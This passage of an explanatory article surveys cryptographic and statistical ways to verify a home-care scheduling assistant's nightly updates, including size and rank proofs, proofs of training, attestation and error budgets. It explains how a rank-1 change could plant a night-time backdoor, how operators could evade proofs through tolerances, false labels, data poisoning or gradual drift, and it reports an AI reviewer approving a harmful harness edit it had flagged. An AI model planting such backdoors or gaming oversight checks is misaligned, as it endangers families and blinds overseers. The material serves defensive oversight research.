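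Some slack is acceptable if the policy allows for it. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026), a paper on private database searches, includes a projection-based size proof with a stated slack of √(337/30), or about 3.35, and a slower proof with none. A regulator who knows this could divide her limit by 3.35 beforehand. She can't correct for the slack if a paper gives it as 1.35 when it is really 4.4.

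### An exact proof and its price

The exact method depends on a theorem that Lagrange proved in 1770: every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. Ma and colleagues use it as follows. Suppose the limit is 6 and three weights change by 3, −4 and 2. The squares add up to 29, which is 7 less than 36, the square of the limit. The prover finds four squares that fill the gap, here 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, and proves in zero knowledge that

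3² + (−4)² + 2² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 6².

If the first change were 5, the squares would add up to 45 and the gap would be −9. No squares add up to a negative number, so the prover could not find squares that add up to the gap.

But the proof works modulo a prime. If the prime is 1,009, −9 is equivalent to 1,000, which equals 30² + 10² + 0² + 0², so the cheat succeeds. The prover therefore also has to show that every number in the equation is small. Here each must be below about 8.5, which rules out the 30. The squares of seven such numbers add up to at most about 505, which is too small to wrap around 1,009. This second proof can be approximate because it only has to prevent wrapping, and the prime used in practice is enormous.

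The drawback is that the prover has to process every weight. Zhu and colleagues timed two systems with exact proofs on one thread of a laptop processor. For an update of 100,000 weights, ACORN took 261 seconds per participant and *RoFL* (2021) took 502, while the random test took 9.3. For a million weights, both exact systems ran out of memory, and the random test took 79 seconds. If ACORN's time kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take about 12 hours, and the assistant has to process a hundred of them overnight.

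The assistant's policy allows a shortcut, however, because it limits rank as well as size. Like an adapter, a change of rank 8 is the product of a tall matrix F and a wide matrix G, which together have 65,536 entries instead of 16.8 million. The squared size of the product can be computed from the factors alone, by taking the inner products of F's columns with one another and of G's rows with one another, multiplying the matching results and adding them up. In the earlier rank-1 example, the factors (2, 3) and (1, 2) have squared sizes of 13 and 5, which multiply to 65, the same as 2² + 4² + 3² + 6². An exact proof that used this shortcut would need its own security analysis, but it would process 256 times fewer numbers.

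### Rounding and rank

Both the shortcut and the rank check assume that the change has low rank, but rounding can raise the rank. For example, a change with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) has rank 1. If the computer keeps only one decimal place, the last entry becomes 0.2 or 0.3, so neither row is a multiple of the other and the rank becomes 2.

The same thing happens when an operator merges an adapter into the model's main weights, which computers usually store with only 16 bits each. The rounding errors follow no pattern, so the difference between the merged matrices will almost certainly have a rank in the thousands. An honest update would then fail a limit of 8, because the polynomial check tests exact rank, however small the errors are. Shang and colleagues observe that ordinary fine-tuning has a low *effective rank*, which ignores directions in which almost nothing changes, but their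 check counts those directions too. They encode weights as fixed-point numbers, which makes the check itself exact, and leave open how to handle training that mixes number formats of different precision.

One solution is for the operator to prove that the change is a rank-8 matrix plus a matrix of rounding errors, each below a certain size. This requires a size proof for all 16.8 million errors, and someone could hide a small deliberate change among them.

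Never merging the adapter would be simpler. The server can keep the original weights frozen, store the adapter's two factors separately, and combine their outputs when it answers a message. The operator commits to the factors as whole numbers, so the difference between two nights' adapters is exact. With rank-4 adapters, that difference has rank at most 8, so the rank clause follows from the shape of the matrices. The overseer only has to check that the commitment to the frozen weights never changes and that the server loads the factors recorded in the log.

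Rounding matters much less for a limit on size, because many tiny errors change the total only slightly and the policy can include a margin for them. Zhu and colleagues have to round their random multipliers, so they raise their threshold a little to allow for the error.

### How short a proof can be

Shang and colleagues also present a theorem that seems to restrict which policies an operator can prove compliance with. It states that the length of a proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights when the rule allows changes without any special structure, such as any change to a tenth of the weights. According to the abstract, this shows that short proofs require structure.

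The theorem applies only to information-theoretic proofs, which must withstand a cheater with unlimited computing power. Overseers can usually accept a weaker guarantee. The security of hash functions and commitments already depends on the assumption that nobody can do certain calculations in practice, and under the same kind of assumption, a short proof can cover almost any rule that a computer can check. The paper's baseline, a general-purpose proof system called Groth16, uses 192 bytes to prove that an update obeys the size limit.

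Even within the theorem's scope, the argument for it has a gap. In the argument, two people each hold one of the two models and are allowed a single short message. One of them runs the prover and sends the proof to the other, but the prover needs both models and she has only one. Another version of the paper lets the verifier see both models, but then the verifier can count the changes itself and needs no proof.

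Structure mainly saves the prover time. The paper puts the time to produce the Groth16 proof at about 11 hours. This figure may overstate the advantage of the specialised methods, since *RoFL* reports that another system, Bulletproofs, is much faster than Groth16 at proving that committed numbers lie within a range.

### Small changes with large effects

Suppose the operator uses a sound proof, and Tuesday's change really is small and low-rank. This rules out some serious kinds of cheating, such as replacing the assistant's model with a different one, which would almost certainly have produced a large, full-rank difference. The overseer knows that Tuesday's weights are close to Monday's, but the assistant may still behave very differently.

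A change of rank 1 is enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Such a change has the form baᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. When a layer of the network receives an input x, the change adds

b × (a · x)

to its output. The list a determines which inputs trigger the change, and b determines what happens to them. If a matched the pattern that the layer produces for requests outside working hours, and b pushed the output towards "no nurse is free", families who wrote at night would have to wait until Thursday. For messages that don't match the pattern, a · x is close to zero and the assistant behaves as before.

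A size limit of ε keeps the added output to at most ε times the length of x. With a limit of 0.05 and an input of length 100, the output can move by up to 5. That may or may not be enough to change a booking, depending on the rest of the network, which neither limit covers. A stricter ε would make such an attack harder, but it would also restrict what the assistant can learn from honest training. Many permitted changes in a row can also add up to a large one.

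Shang and colleagues accept that small changes to weights can have disproportionate effects, but argue that attacks typically need large or coordinated changes, so the limits at least reduce an attacker's options. That is plausible for crude attacks, but adapters of ordinary rank can also carry backdoors, and the paper cites PEFTGuard, a tool other researchers built to detect them. To find the backdoor in this example, an overseer would have to test how Tuesday's version responds to a fall reported at two in the morning.

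## How can the making of an update, or its result, be checked in secret?

A proof that Tuesday's update was small and low-rank doesn't show how the new version responds to a fall reported at two in the morning, or whether the company trained it on a health record. An overseer who wants to check these things without seeing the weights or the conversations has four main options. The operator can prove that it carried out each training step correctly, or prove how the new version scored on a test. A trusted party can repeat the training, or protected hardware can sign a statement about what it ran. The ban on health records is hard to check with any of these methods, because it depends on what a text means.

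### Proving each step of the training

In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples (the forward pass), the computer works out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. A *proof of training* covers all of this. For Tuesday night, the operator would prove this statement:

The operator knows conversations D, weights W₀ and W*, and salts that open the three published commitments, and running the declared training program on D turns W₀ into W*.

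Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. Many systems check such sums with the *sumcheck protocol*. Suppose the operator claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y adds up to 14 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier could add 1, 4, 3 and 6 herself, but real sums can have millions of terms. Instead, they proceed as follows:

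1. The operator adds up over y only and sends the result, 5 + 4x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 9, add up to 14. She then picks a random x, say 7, where the formula gives 33.
2. The operator sends g(7, y), which is 15 + 3y. The verifier checks that 15 and 18 add up to 33 and picks a random y, say 4, where the formula gives 27.
3. The verifier computes g(7, 4) directly and also gets 27.

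An operator who falsely claimed 15 would have to send a wrong formula at the start. The wrong and correct formulas are different straight lines, which meet in at most one point, so they would almost certainly give different values at a random x. The operator would then have another false claim to defend, and the last check would expose it. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of 16.8 million terms takes only 24 rounds. In a real proof, g depends on hidden weights, so the operator has to use the commitments to prove g's value at the final point.

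Neural networks also contain steps that are neither sums nor products. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover supplies the absolute value of each input and a bit for its sign. For an input of −3, the prover supplies 3 and 0. The verifier can then use ordinary arithmetic to check that the input is 3 × (2 × 0 − 1) = −3 and the output is 3 × 0 = 0. The same bit determines whether the error signal passes through the ReLU in the backward pass. On a network with 10 million weights, a proof took less than a second per batch of 64 images.

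The first practical proofs of training covered only logistic regression, a relatively simple method. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), preparation took close to an hour, and producing a proof then took just under ten minutes. Policharla (2024), summarizing that work, puts the overhead at about 4,000 times relative to the training itself.

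*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that suits an agent that keeps learning because the operator doesn't have to fix the number of training steps in advance. Kaizen took 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove each step on VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million weights. zkDL's network was about the same size, but the two times are hard to compare because the network designs and proof systems differ.

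As Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out, the work needed to prove the whole training process grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the scheduling assistant trains on 640 conversations a night, in ten batches of 64. At Kaizen's speed, proving one night's training would take about two and a half hours for a network the size of VGG-11. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the proof would take about 13 days for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

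### A claim of 17 seconds per step

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs for language models with adapters. Before training, the operator publishes a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the data and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the data's sources and licences, the code that prepared it, the adapter's rank, the optimizer's settings and limits on how many examples of each category training may use. For each training step, the operator proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the gradients and optimizer followed the manifest. The operator then combines these proofs into one.

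The limits on categories, or *quotas*, could express the ban on health records. Over one pass through the data, the proof enforces

M·e(1) + M·e(2) + … + M·e(T) ≤ γ

where e(t) has a 1 for each example that step t used and a 0 for every other, M records which category each example belongs to, and γ is the list of limits. The home-care company would set the limit for the category "health" to 0.

Generating a proof took 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds. At the reported 12.2 seconds per step, generating proofs for the assistant's rank-4 adapter would take about two minutes a night. The arithmetic needed for the proof also raised the models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 2 to 3%.

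Akgül and colleagues report zero quota violations across all their runs, but no other result was possible, because their software treats a violation as an error and stops before it produces a final proof. The result shows that honest training can finish within the quotas, but it doesn't measure how often the system catches cheats. Their tests with deliberate violations are better evidence. The proofs failed when they raised the learning rate or changed an optimizer setting partway through, which suggests that the *circuit*, the list of equations that the proof enforces, includes those settings. A determined cheater would look for an equation missing from the circuit, which is harder to test for.

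The paper's own description may contain one such gap. Computers have to approximate some functions inside a proof, so the circuit accepts each new weight if it is within a tolerance of the correct result. The tolerance includes an error allowance of 0.003. Adapters commonly train with a learning rate of around 0.0001, and AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, typically moves a weight by about that much per step. If the tolerance applies as written, a cheating operator could move each weight some 30 times as far as honest training would, in any direction. Such a change would not break the commitments or the proof system, though Akgül and colleagues argue that exploiting the tolerance would require breaking one of them. Separate proofs of size and rank would still limit the damage.

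The scheme also has two ways to choose batches, and each has a weakness. In the first, the overseer can recompute the choice, and the operator reveals a hash of each example it used. The paper's formula for these hashes has no salt, so an outsider could guess a short message and check the guess against the hashes. In the second, the choice stays hidden and depends on a secret number the operator picks. Unless the operator commits to that number beforehand, it can try many numbers and keep the resulting model it likes best.

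### Questions about hidden data

The quotas count labels that the operator attached to its own data. A stricter check would examine the conversations themselves. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that can do this. The operator commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then name any function F of the data and weights. The operator computes F and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct for the committed data and weights.

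For the ban on health records, F could run version 2 of the company's classifier on every conversation and count those it flags. The overseer would learn only that the count is zero. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran a similar check for copyright, proving that none of 1,020 training photographs closely resembled a given protected image. The proof cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At that price, checking 640 conversations would cost about $64 a night, if the text classifier were no more expensive to prove than their small image model.

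This check needs the proof of training as well. Without it, the company could commit to a harmless set of conversations, answer every question about that set truthfully, and train on a different one. The proof of training takes the most computation. For a small image network, it took between 48 and 328 seconds per photograph, depending on numerical precision, so proving training on 640 photographs one after another at the highest precision would take about 58 hours.

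ZkAudit avoids two problems that arise in other schemes. It takes the order of the training examples from a public source of randomness, so the operator can't keep reshuffling them until it likes the result. It also doesn't rely on the company to generate the public parameters. It can reuse a set that more than 75 participants generated together, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. It does reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights.

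### Proving a test score

An overseer who cares mainly about how the assistant behaves can leave the training out of the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that a finished model reaches a certain score, whose cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a proof of this second type for language models. The order of events is essential:

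1. The overseer chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The operator commits to the weights.
3. The overseer chooses the test messages and sends them to the operator.
4. The operator runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

The weights are fixed before the operator sees the messages, so the operator can't train the model to pass that particular test. The usual score is the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the words of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gave each word. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

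This could expose the backdoor that tells families "no nurse is free" at night. The overseer writes reports of falls, each in a daytime and a night-time version, with "a nurse is on the way" as the desired answer. The operator proves the difference

v = loss on the night messages − loss on the day messages.

Liang and colleagues suggest using the same kind of difference to compare how a model treats two groups. A large v would show that the assistant is less likely to send help at night. The test would miss a backdoor whose trigger the overseer didn't think to include.

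Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These times cover only selected operations. They measured each operation separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the times, interpolating some of them for the larger models. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds. Each proving time is for a single text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so proving a hundred test messages of that length one at a time would take 68 to 98 minutes for the smaller models.

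These figures make the 16.8 seconds reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* hard to interpret. With that paper's settings, one training step processes 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each, which is 256 times as many tokens as in the figures above, and the proof has to cover the backward pass too. Akgül and colleagues used up to four GPUs where Liang and colleagues used one, but that explains only a small part of the difference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does not name the base model or give its size. The model may have been very small, or the proof may have covered less of the computation than the description implies. The paper's cost formula counts the adapter's weights and the attention layers, although the error signal also has to pass through the frozen weights to reach most of the adapter.

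Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how the operator trained the model. At most, the overseer could ask for the assistant's loss on a particular health record, since a very low loss could be a sign that it had memorised the record. But she would need to have the record already, and Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a model trained on a given text.

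The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the overseer also has to know that the copy behaves like the version that answers families. The operator sees the test messages, which could end up in the next night's training data, so the overseer needs new messages for every test.

### Running the training again

The simplest check is for a trusted auditor to repeat the training, which requires no cryptographic proof. The company gives the auditor Monday's weights, Tuesday's conversations and the random numbers used in training, and the auditor checks whether the repeated run produces Tuesday's weights. The auditor sees everything but can keep it from the regulator and the public. Repeating the run takes about as much computation as the original, which is little for one night's adapter.

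Even an honest rerun may produce slightly different weights, because computers round the result of each operation. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total stays 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that results sometimes differ even between two runs on the same platform. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow, and even one different digit changes the hash.

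Allen and colleagues describe several remedies. A system called Verde forces the operations into a fixed order so that different types of hardware give identical results. Another method computes in higher precision, rounds after each intermediate step, and logs some of the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. A third option is to accept any result within a certain distance of the auditor's. This is easier to arrange, but Allen and colleagues warn that a dishonest party could search within that distance for weights that produce malicious behavior.

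If the results differ, an outside referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole night. The company and the auditor each commit to their weights after every step. The referee compares the commitments halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With ten steps, the referee needs at most four comparisons to find the step where the two runs diverged, and has to repeat only that step.

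The auditor can also save effort by checking a random sample of nights, chosen after the company has published its commitments. If the auditor checks one night in ten, a company that cheats once has a 90% chance of escaping, while one that cheats on 44 nights has about a 1% chance. Random checks are therefore a good way to catch a company that repeatedly uses health records, but they would probably miss a single backdoor.

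The main difficulty is finding an auditor whom both sides trust. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the auditor needs expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets. Policharla adds that the companies under audit have typically paid their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In theory, several parties could share the computation so that none of them sees the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that protecting such a scheme against cheating could require the parties to exchange up to 5 petabytes of data to train one small image network, at a cost of $450,000. ZkAudit's auditor neither exposes nor repeats the training, so Liang and colleagues are mistaken in grouping it with methods that do.

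### Hardware that vouches for a program

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including software that the machine's owner controls. When the program loads, the chip hashes it. The chip can then sign a statement, called an *attestation*, containing this hash and whatever the program reports, such as commitments to the conversations and the old and new weights. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program she approved.

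For the ban on health records, the approved program would receive the conversations, remove those that a classifier flags, train on the rest, and delete its copy of the data. The program would run at nearly normal speed, so the company could use a far better classifier than it could run inside a zero-knowledge proof. If families' messages went to the program over an encrypted connection, even the company's staff would not need to see the training data.

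Allen and colleagues consider this approach highly efficient but suitable only where one can make assumptions about the hardware's operator. Such hardware is well past the experimental stage, and as of August 2026 it helped build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum. But organisations that pool medical records still mostly use ordinary cloud services with access controls and legal agreements. One reason for caution is that attackers keep finding side channels, such as patterns of timing or memory use, that reveal what a protected program is doing. People with physical access to a machine can also defeat some of its protections, which matters if the home-care company owns the machine.

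Training can also be slow if the program has to move a lot of data in and out of the protected area. Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of only 3–6%, but they normally left the activations and gradients outside. They protected the software that selected the batches and prepared the proofs. Their attestation therefore covers less than the home-care company would need.

The table compares the methods for one night's training and the ban on health records.

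| Method | What it can establish | Who can see the conversations | What the overseer has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | The new weights came from committed conversations that all passed the check | The operator | The cryptography, the circuit, and the labels or classifier | Two minutes by Akgül and colleagues' figures; 2.5 hours at Kaizen's speed, for a much smaller model |
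| Proof of a test score | At most, that the model shows no sign of having memorised a record the overseer already has | The operator | The cryptography and the choice of test | 41–59 seconds per 512-token text, for selected operations |
| Rerun | The new weights came from the conversations that the auditor received and could read | The operator and the auditor | The auditor | About the same as the training |
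| Attestation | An approved program filtered the conversations and trained on the rest | Possibly nobody outside the protected program | The chip, its maker, its physical security and the program | A little more than the training, unless moving data is slow |

For the home-care company, attestation is probably the best routine check today, especially if the hardware is in a data centre that the company doesn't control. An auditor could also rerun a few nights to catch some failures of the hardware or the classifier. Proofs of training would require less trust than either, but the evidence that they work for a realistic language model is still weak.

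### False labels and undeclared data

Even a perfect proof about the committed data can't show that the data is what the company says it is. Suppose Tuesday's training uses three conversations, and the third contains the message "Dad fell again". With correct labels, the row of M for health records is (0, 0, 1). The count is 1, which exceeds the limit of 0, so the proof fails. If the company labels the third conversation "general", the row becomes (0, 0, 0), the count is 0, and the proof succeeds. The message and the training are the same in both cases, and the second proof is valid for the labels the company committed to.

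Replacing the labels with a classifier makes this kind of cheating harder, because the company can no longer choose the answer directly. But the classifier can make mistakes, and a company with a copy of it can reword a message until it passes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. An attacker could send the assistant hundreds of messages that teach it to ignore falls at night. None would have to be a health record, and the company could truthfully prove that it had trained on them correctly.

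A proof of training does prevent the company from secretly adding a fourth conversation to Tuesday's batch, since this would change the resulting weights. Undeclared data can still influence the assistant in other ways:

- The weights at the start of the proof may already reflect health records. The proof covers only what happened after that point.
- The company can have another model summarise its care notes and add the summaries to the training data as ordinary text.
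- The company can train twenty adapters on permitted conversations, test them on a secret set of health records, and keep the one that does best. The records never enter the training, but they determine which adapter families get.

The log's field for earlier attempts would reveal the other nineteen adapters only if the recorder captured them. The summaries are harder to detect because the company created them before the proof began. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) report in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that existing systems could not fully verify this stage, in which an operator collects and prepares its data. They also knew of no system that covered the whole process from raw data to a model's answers.

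The company could narrow the gap by having an independent message gateway sign each message when it arrives. The proof, or the program in the protected hardware, would then accept only conversations with valid signatures, which would exclude summaries and invented examples. Allen and colleagues describe similar tools for data from websites, and stress that the tools establish where data came from but not whether it is correct. A signature on "Dad fell again" would show that a family sent the message, but the classifier would still have to recognise it as a health record.

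If it failed to, the operator could at least limit the effect of any one conversation by capping its influence on the weights and adding random noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that an operator did this at every step. Liang and colleagues cite one that took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights, so the company would need attestation or a rerun to check this as well.

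## If every update complies, does the whole history comply?

Suppose the overseer has checked a sound proof for every nightly update in the scheduling assistant's log. For two clauses of the policy, these proofs also establish compliance for the whole year. If no night's training data contained a health record, the year's data contained none, and if urgency stayed within 80 every day, it never rose above 80. The proofs don't give the same assurance for the clauses on size and rank, because those clauses limit only how much the weights can change in one night, and the nightly changes can add up to one that exceeds those limits.

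### Small steps in one direction

If each nightly update can move a weight matrix by at most ε, n updates can move it by up to nε. With ε at 0.05, a year of full-sized changes in the same direction moves it by 18.25. Changes in unrelated directions add up much more slowly, to about ε√n, or 0.96 after a year. Honest training probably falls between the two, but an operator who wanted to introduce a forbidden change gradually would make every update in the same direction.

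The ranks of successive updates can add up too. A change to only eight rows of a matrix has a rank of at most 8. An operator could rewrite rows 1 to 8 of a 768-by-768 matrix on the first night, rows 9 to 16 on the second, and the last eight rows on the 96th. Every number in the matrix could then be different. On the assistant's 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this would take 512 nights, or longer if the size limit also slowed the rewriting.

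Keeping the adapter separate from the main weights avoids the rounding problem and solves this one too. The total change from the frozen model never has a rank above 4, however often the assistant retrains its rank-4 adapter. Ranks add up only if the company merges each night's adapter into the main weights and starts a new one, though the size of the change can grow either way.

### Six reminders

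Unlike sizes and ranks, which add up predictably, edits to an agent's instructions can interact in ways nobody tested. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model repeatedly edits another's harness, and a fixed program rejects any edit that makes a previously solved task fail. In a test of customer dialogues for a telecom company, five edits in a row passed this check, each adding a reminder to the agent's rules. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones.

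The model that reviewed the sixth reminder flagged that the last five edits had all been of the same type. It approved the edit anyway because most of the predicted improvements had occurred and the system had recorded no regressions. The sixth reminder cut the success rate by 14.0 percentage points, to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system had replaced all the reminders.

The paper's explanation is that the check was too coarse. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and one success is enough. If an edit lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 70%, the chance of solving the task falls only from 99% to 91%, so the check will usually miss the change. This explains how small losses could build up, but not how the sixth edit passed, because a 14-point drop in the same measure means that some previously solved tasks did fail.

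In a longer run on 103 research questions, the success rate declined more gradually, from a peak of 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% by round 15. When the system kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks, the success rate reached 87.4% with no later decline. All these figures come from the tasks that guided the edits, so performance on new tasks could be worse.

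Improvements don't simply add up either. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four changes to a coding agent separately. Changes to its memory, tools and control software raised its success rate by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 percentage points, and a change to its main prompt lowered it by 2.3. These figures add up to 8.8, but the four changes together gained only 7.3. The model that made the edits correctly predicted 51.4% of the tasks they fixed but only 11.1% of those they broke. An overseer therefore can't calculate an agent's current performance by adding up the effects in its log, and shouldn't rely on the agent's own warnings about side effects.

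### Limiting the total

One remedy is for the company to prove each night that the weights are within a fixed distance, say 1, of the version the overseer approved in June. This takes one more proof like the usual nightly one, with June's commitment in place of last night's. If the weights move 0.05 a night, they reach the limit after 20 nights in a straight line, or after about 400 in unrelated directions. The assistant can still change after that, but only in ways that take it no farther from June's version.

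A lifetime budget is stricter. The company adds up the sizes of the nightly changes and stops training when the total reaches 1, which allows 20 full-sized updates in any direction. If an assistant learns the Christmas rota in December and unlearns it in January, both changes count toward the total. But the overseer can check the total from the log alone. If the company puts each night's size in a Pedersen commitment, multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum, and the company can prove that the sum is below 1 without revealing the size of any one night's change.

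With periodic re-approval, the overseer tests the current version every few months and makes it the new starting point. Learning can then continue indefinitely, but the assistant can end up much farther from where it began. With a distance limit of 1 and re-approval every three months, it could be 4 away from the original after a year. If the overseer only compares each version with the last one she approved, the same decline can continue more slowly.

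In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated such a decline in diagnostic software. They scored each version on the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and gained on at least one. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable, but every two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both scores fell well below those of the original. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials that require only that each new drug be not much worse than the one before.

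Comparing each update with the original version failed in a different simulation, where the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Later versions could lose much of that improvement and still beat the original, so this policy did about as badly as approving everything. Two stricter policies compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the rate of errors. They prevented bio-creep, but in the second simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version gave better average performance because it used a less demanding statistical test.

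A strict check can also stop useful learning altogether. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a check that passes an update only if its gains on failed tasks outweigh the largest loss the policy would tolerate on the others. They prove that the guaranteed gains then add up over many updates, with high probability, provided that the mix of tasks and the scoring stay the same. But the check can't confirm any further improvement once the agent's average score reaches

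1 − (1 − Z)δ − e

where Z is the failure rate, δ is the tolerated average change on tasks that usually succeed, and e is the measurement error. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of requests correctly, δ is 0.05 and e is 0.03. The ceiling is then about 92%, so the check would reject even an update that made the assistant perfect. Cai and colleagues show that a check can go beyond this ceiling if it measures each candidate's own losses and doesn't assume the worst.

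For the assistant's weights, the best routine limit is probably on distance from June's version, with re-approval when the assistant gets close to it. This limit requires one extra proof a night, and unlearning the Christmas rota doesn't count against the assistant. It doesn't cover instructions and memory, so the company has to test behaviour for those.

### Testing until something passes

Behavioural tests use a sample of requests, so a bad update can pass by luck. Suppose the company tests each night's adapter, and a useless or harmful one has a 5% chance of passing. If none of the adapters is an improvement, the chance that at least one passes within n nights is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 nights and 99.4% after 100.

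Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the whole history a single error budget. Their title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test. With a total budget of 5%, the kth test may wrongly pass an update with a probability of at most

0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

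The allowance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting an update that is no improvement is at most 5%. Failed and interrupted tests use up their allowances too, so the log has to include them, and restarting the software must not reset the count.

The test must also stay valid when someone checks the results repeatedly. A company that checks after every request and stops as soon as the new adapter is ahead will pass many bad ones. An *anytime-valid* test prevents this, and one version works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and gives the same requests to the old and new adapters. On each request, she bets half her money that the new one will do better. A win multiplies her money by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie changes nothing. If the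 new adapter is no better, her money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can accept the adapter whenever she reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins. For the tenth test in the schedule above, she would need $2,200, or at least 19 wins.

The stricter threshold makes real improvements harder to accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with at most 512 comparisons detected a modest improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test. At that level, no test with the same data could have detected it more than 14.6% of the time.

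The error budget's benefit over a simple 5% test was also small in their experiments. In a numerical task, accepting whatever passed a quick screening let in at least one non-improving update in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, this happened in none of 2,000 runs, but it took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A fixed 5% test also had no errors, used fewer evaluations than the error budget and ended with a slightly better result. In simulations with more borderline updates, the error budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were accepting updates that had no effect. An error budget is most useful for a long history in which harmful updates are common.

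It also protects the assistant only while conditions stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these methods control errors only if all the data comes from the same distribution. An icy January will bring more falls than June did, so an adapter that passed in June may do badly in January.

### An agent with a certificate for every edit

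*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds an error budget into a coding agent. The underlying model stays frozen, and the agent proposes edits to its own harness. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It uses the results to calculate a lower bound on the improvement, which stays valid however often anyone checks it. It then lowers this bound to allow for the edit's effect on the results later used to judge it. If the bound is too low, the system keeps the old version. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision and the share of the error budget it used, so the certificates form a ledger that an overseer can audit.

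The kth test gets this share of the total budget δ₀:

δ(k) = δ₀ / (3.39 · k · ln²(k + 1)).

With δ₀ at 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the tenth 0.026%, and the 365th about one chance in 860,000. The shares add up to δ₀ without anyone having to set the number of tests in advance.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. According to Sengupta, nobody has proved that these statistical tools remain valid together when the agent generates its own edits and data. The rule also accepts an edit if the lower bound is no worse than a small tolerated loss. If that tolerance is above zero, small losses could add up, as they did in the simulated medical software.

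Sengupta tested the system on 52 real software bugs. Using GPT-5.5, a basic agent fixed 28. A control version, which had the surrounding software and strategy prompts but every algorithm switched off, fixed 29, and the full system fixed 34. The added software and prompts therefore account for one of the six additional fixes, and the algorithms for the other five. With GLM 5.2, the full system fixed four more bugs than the control.

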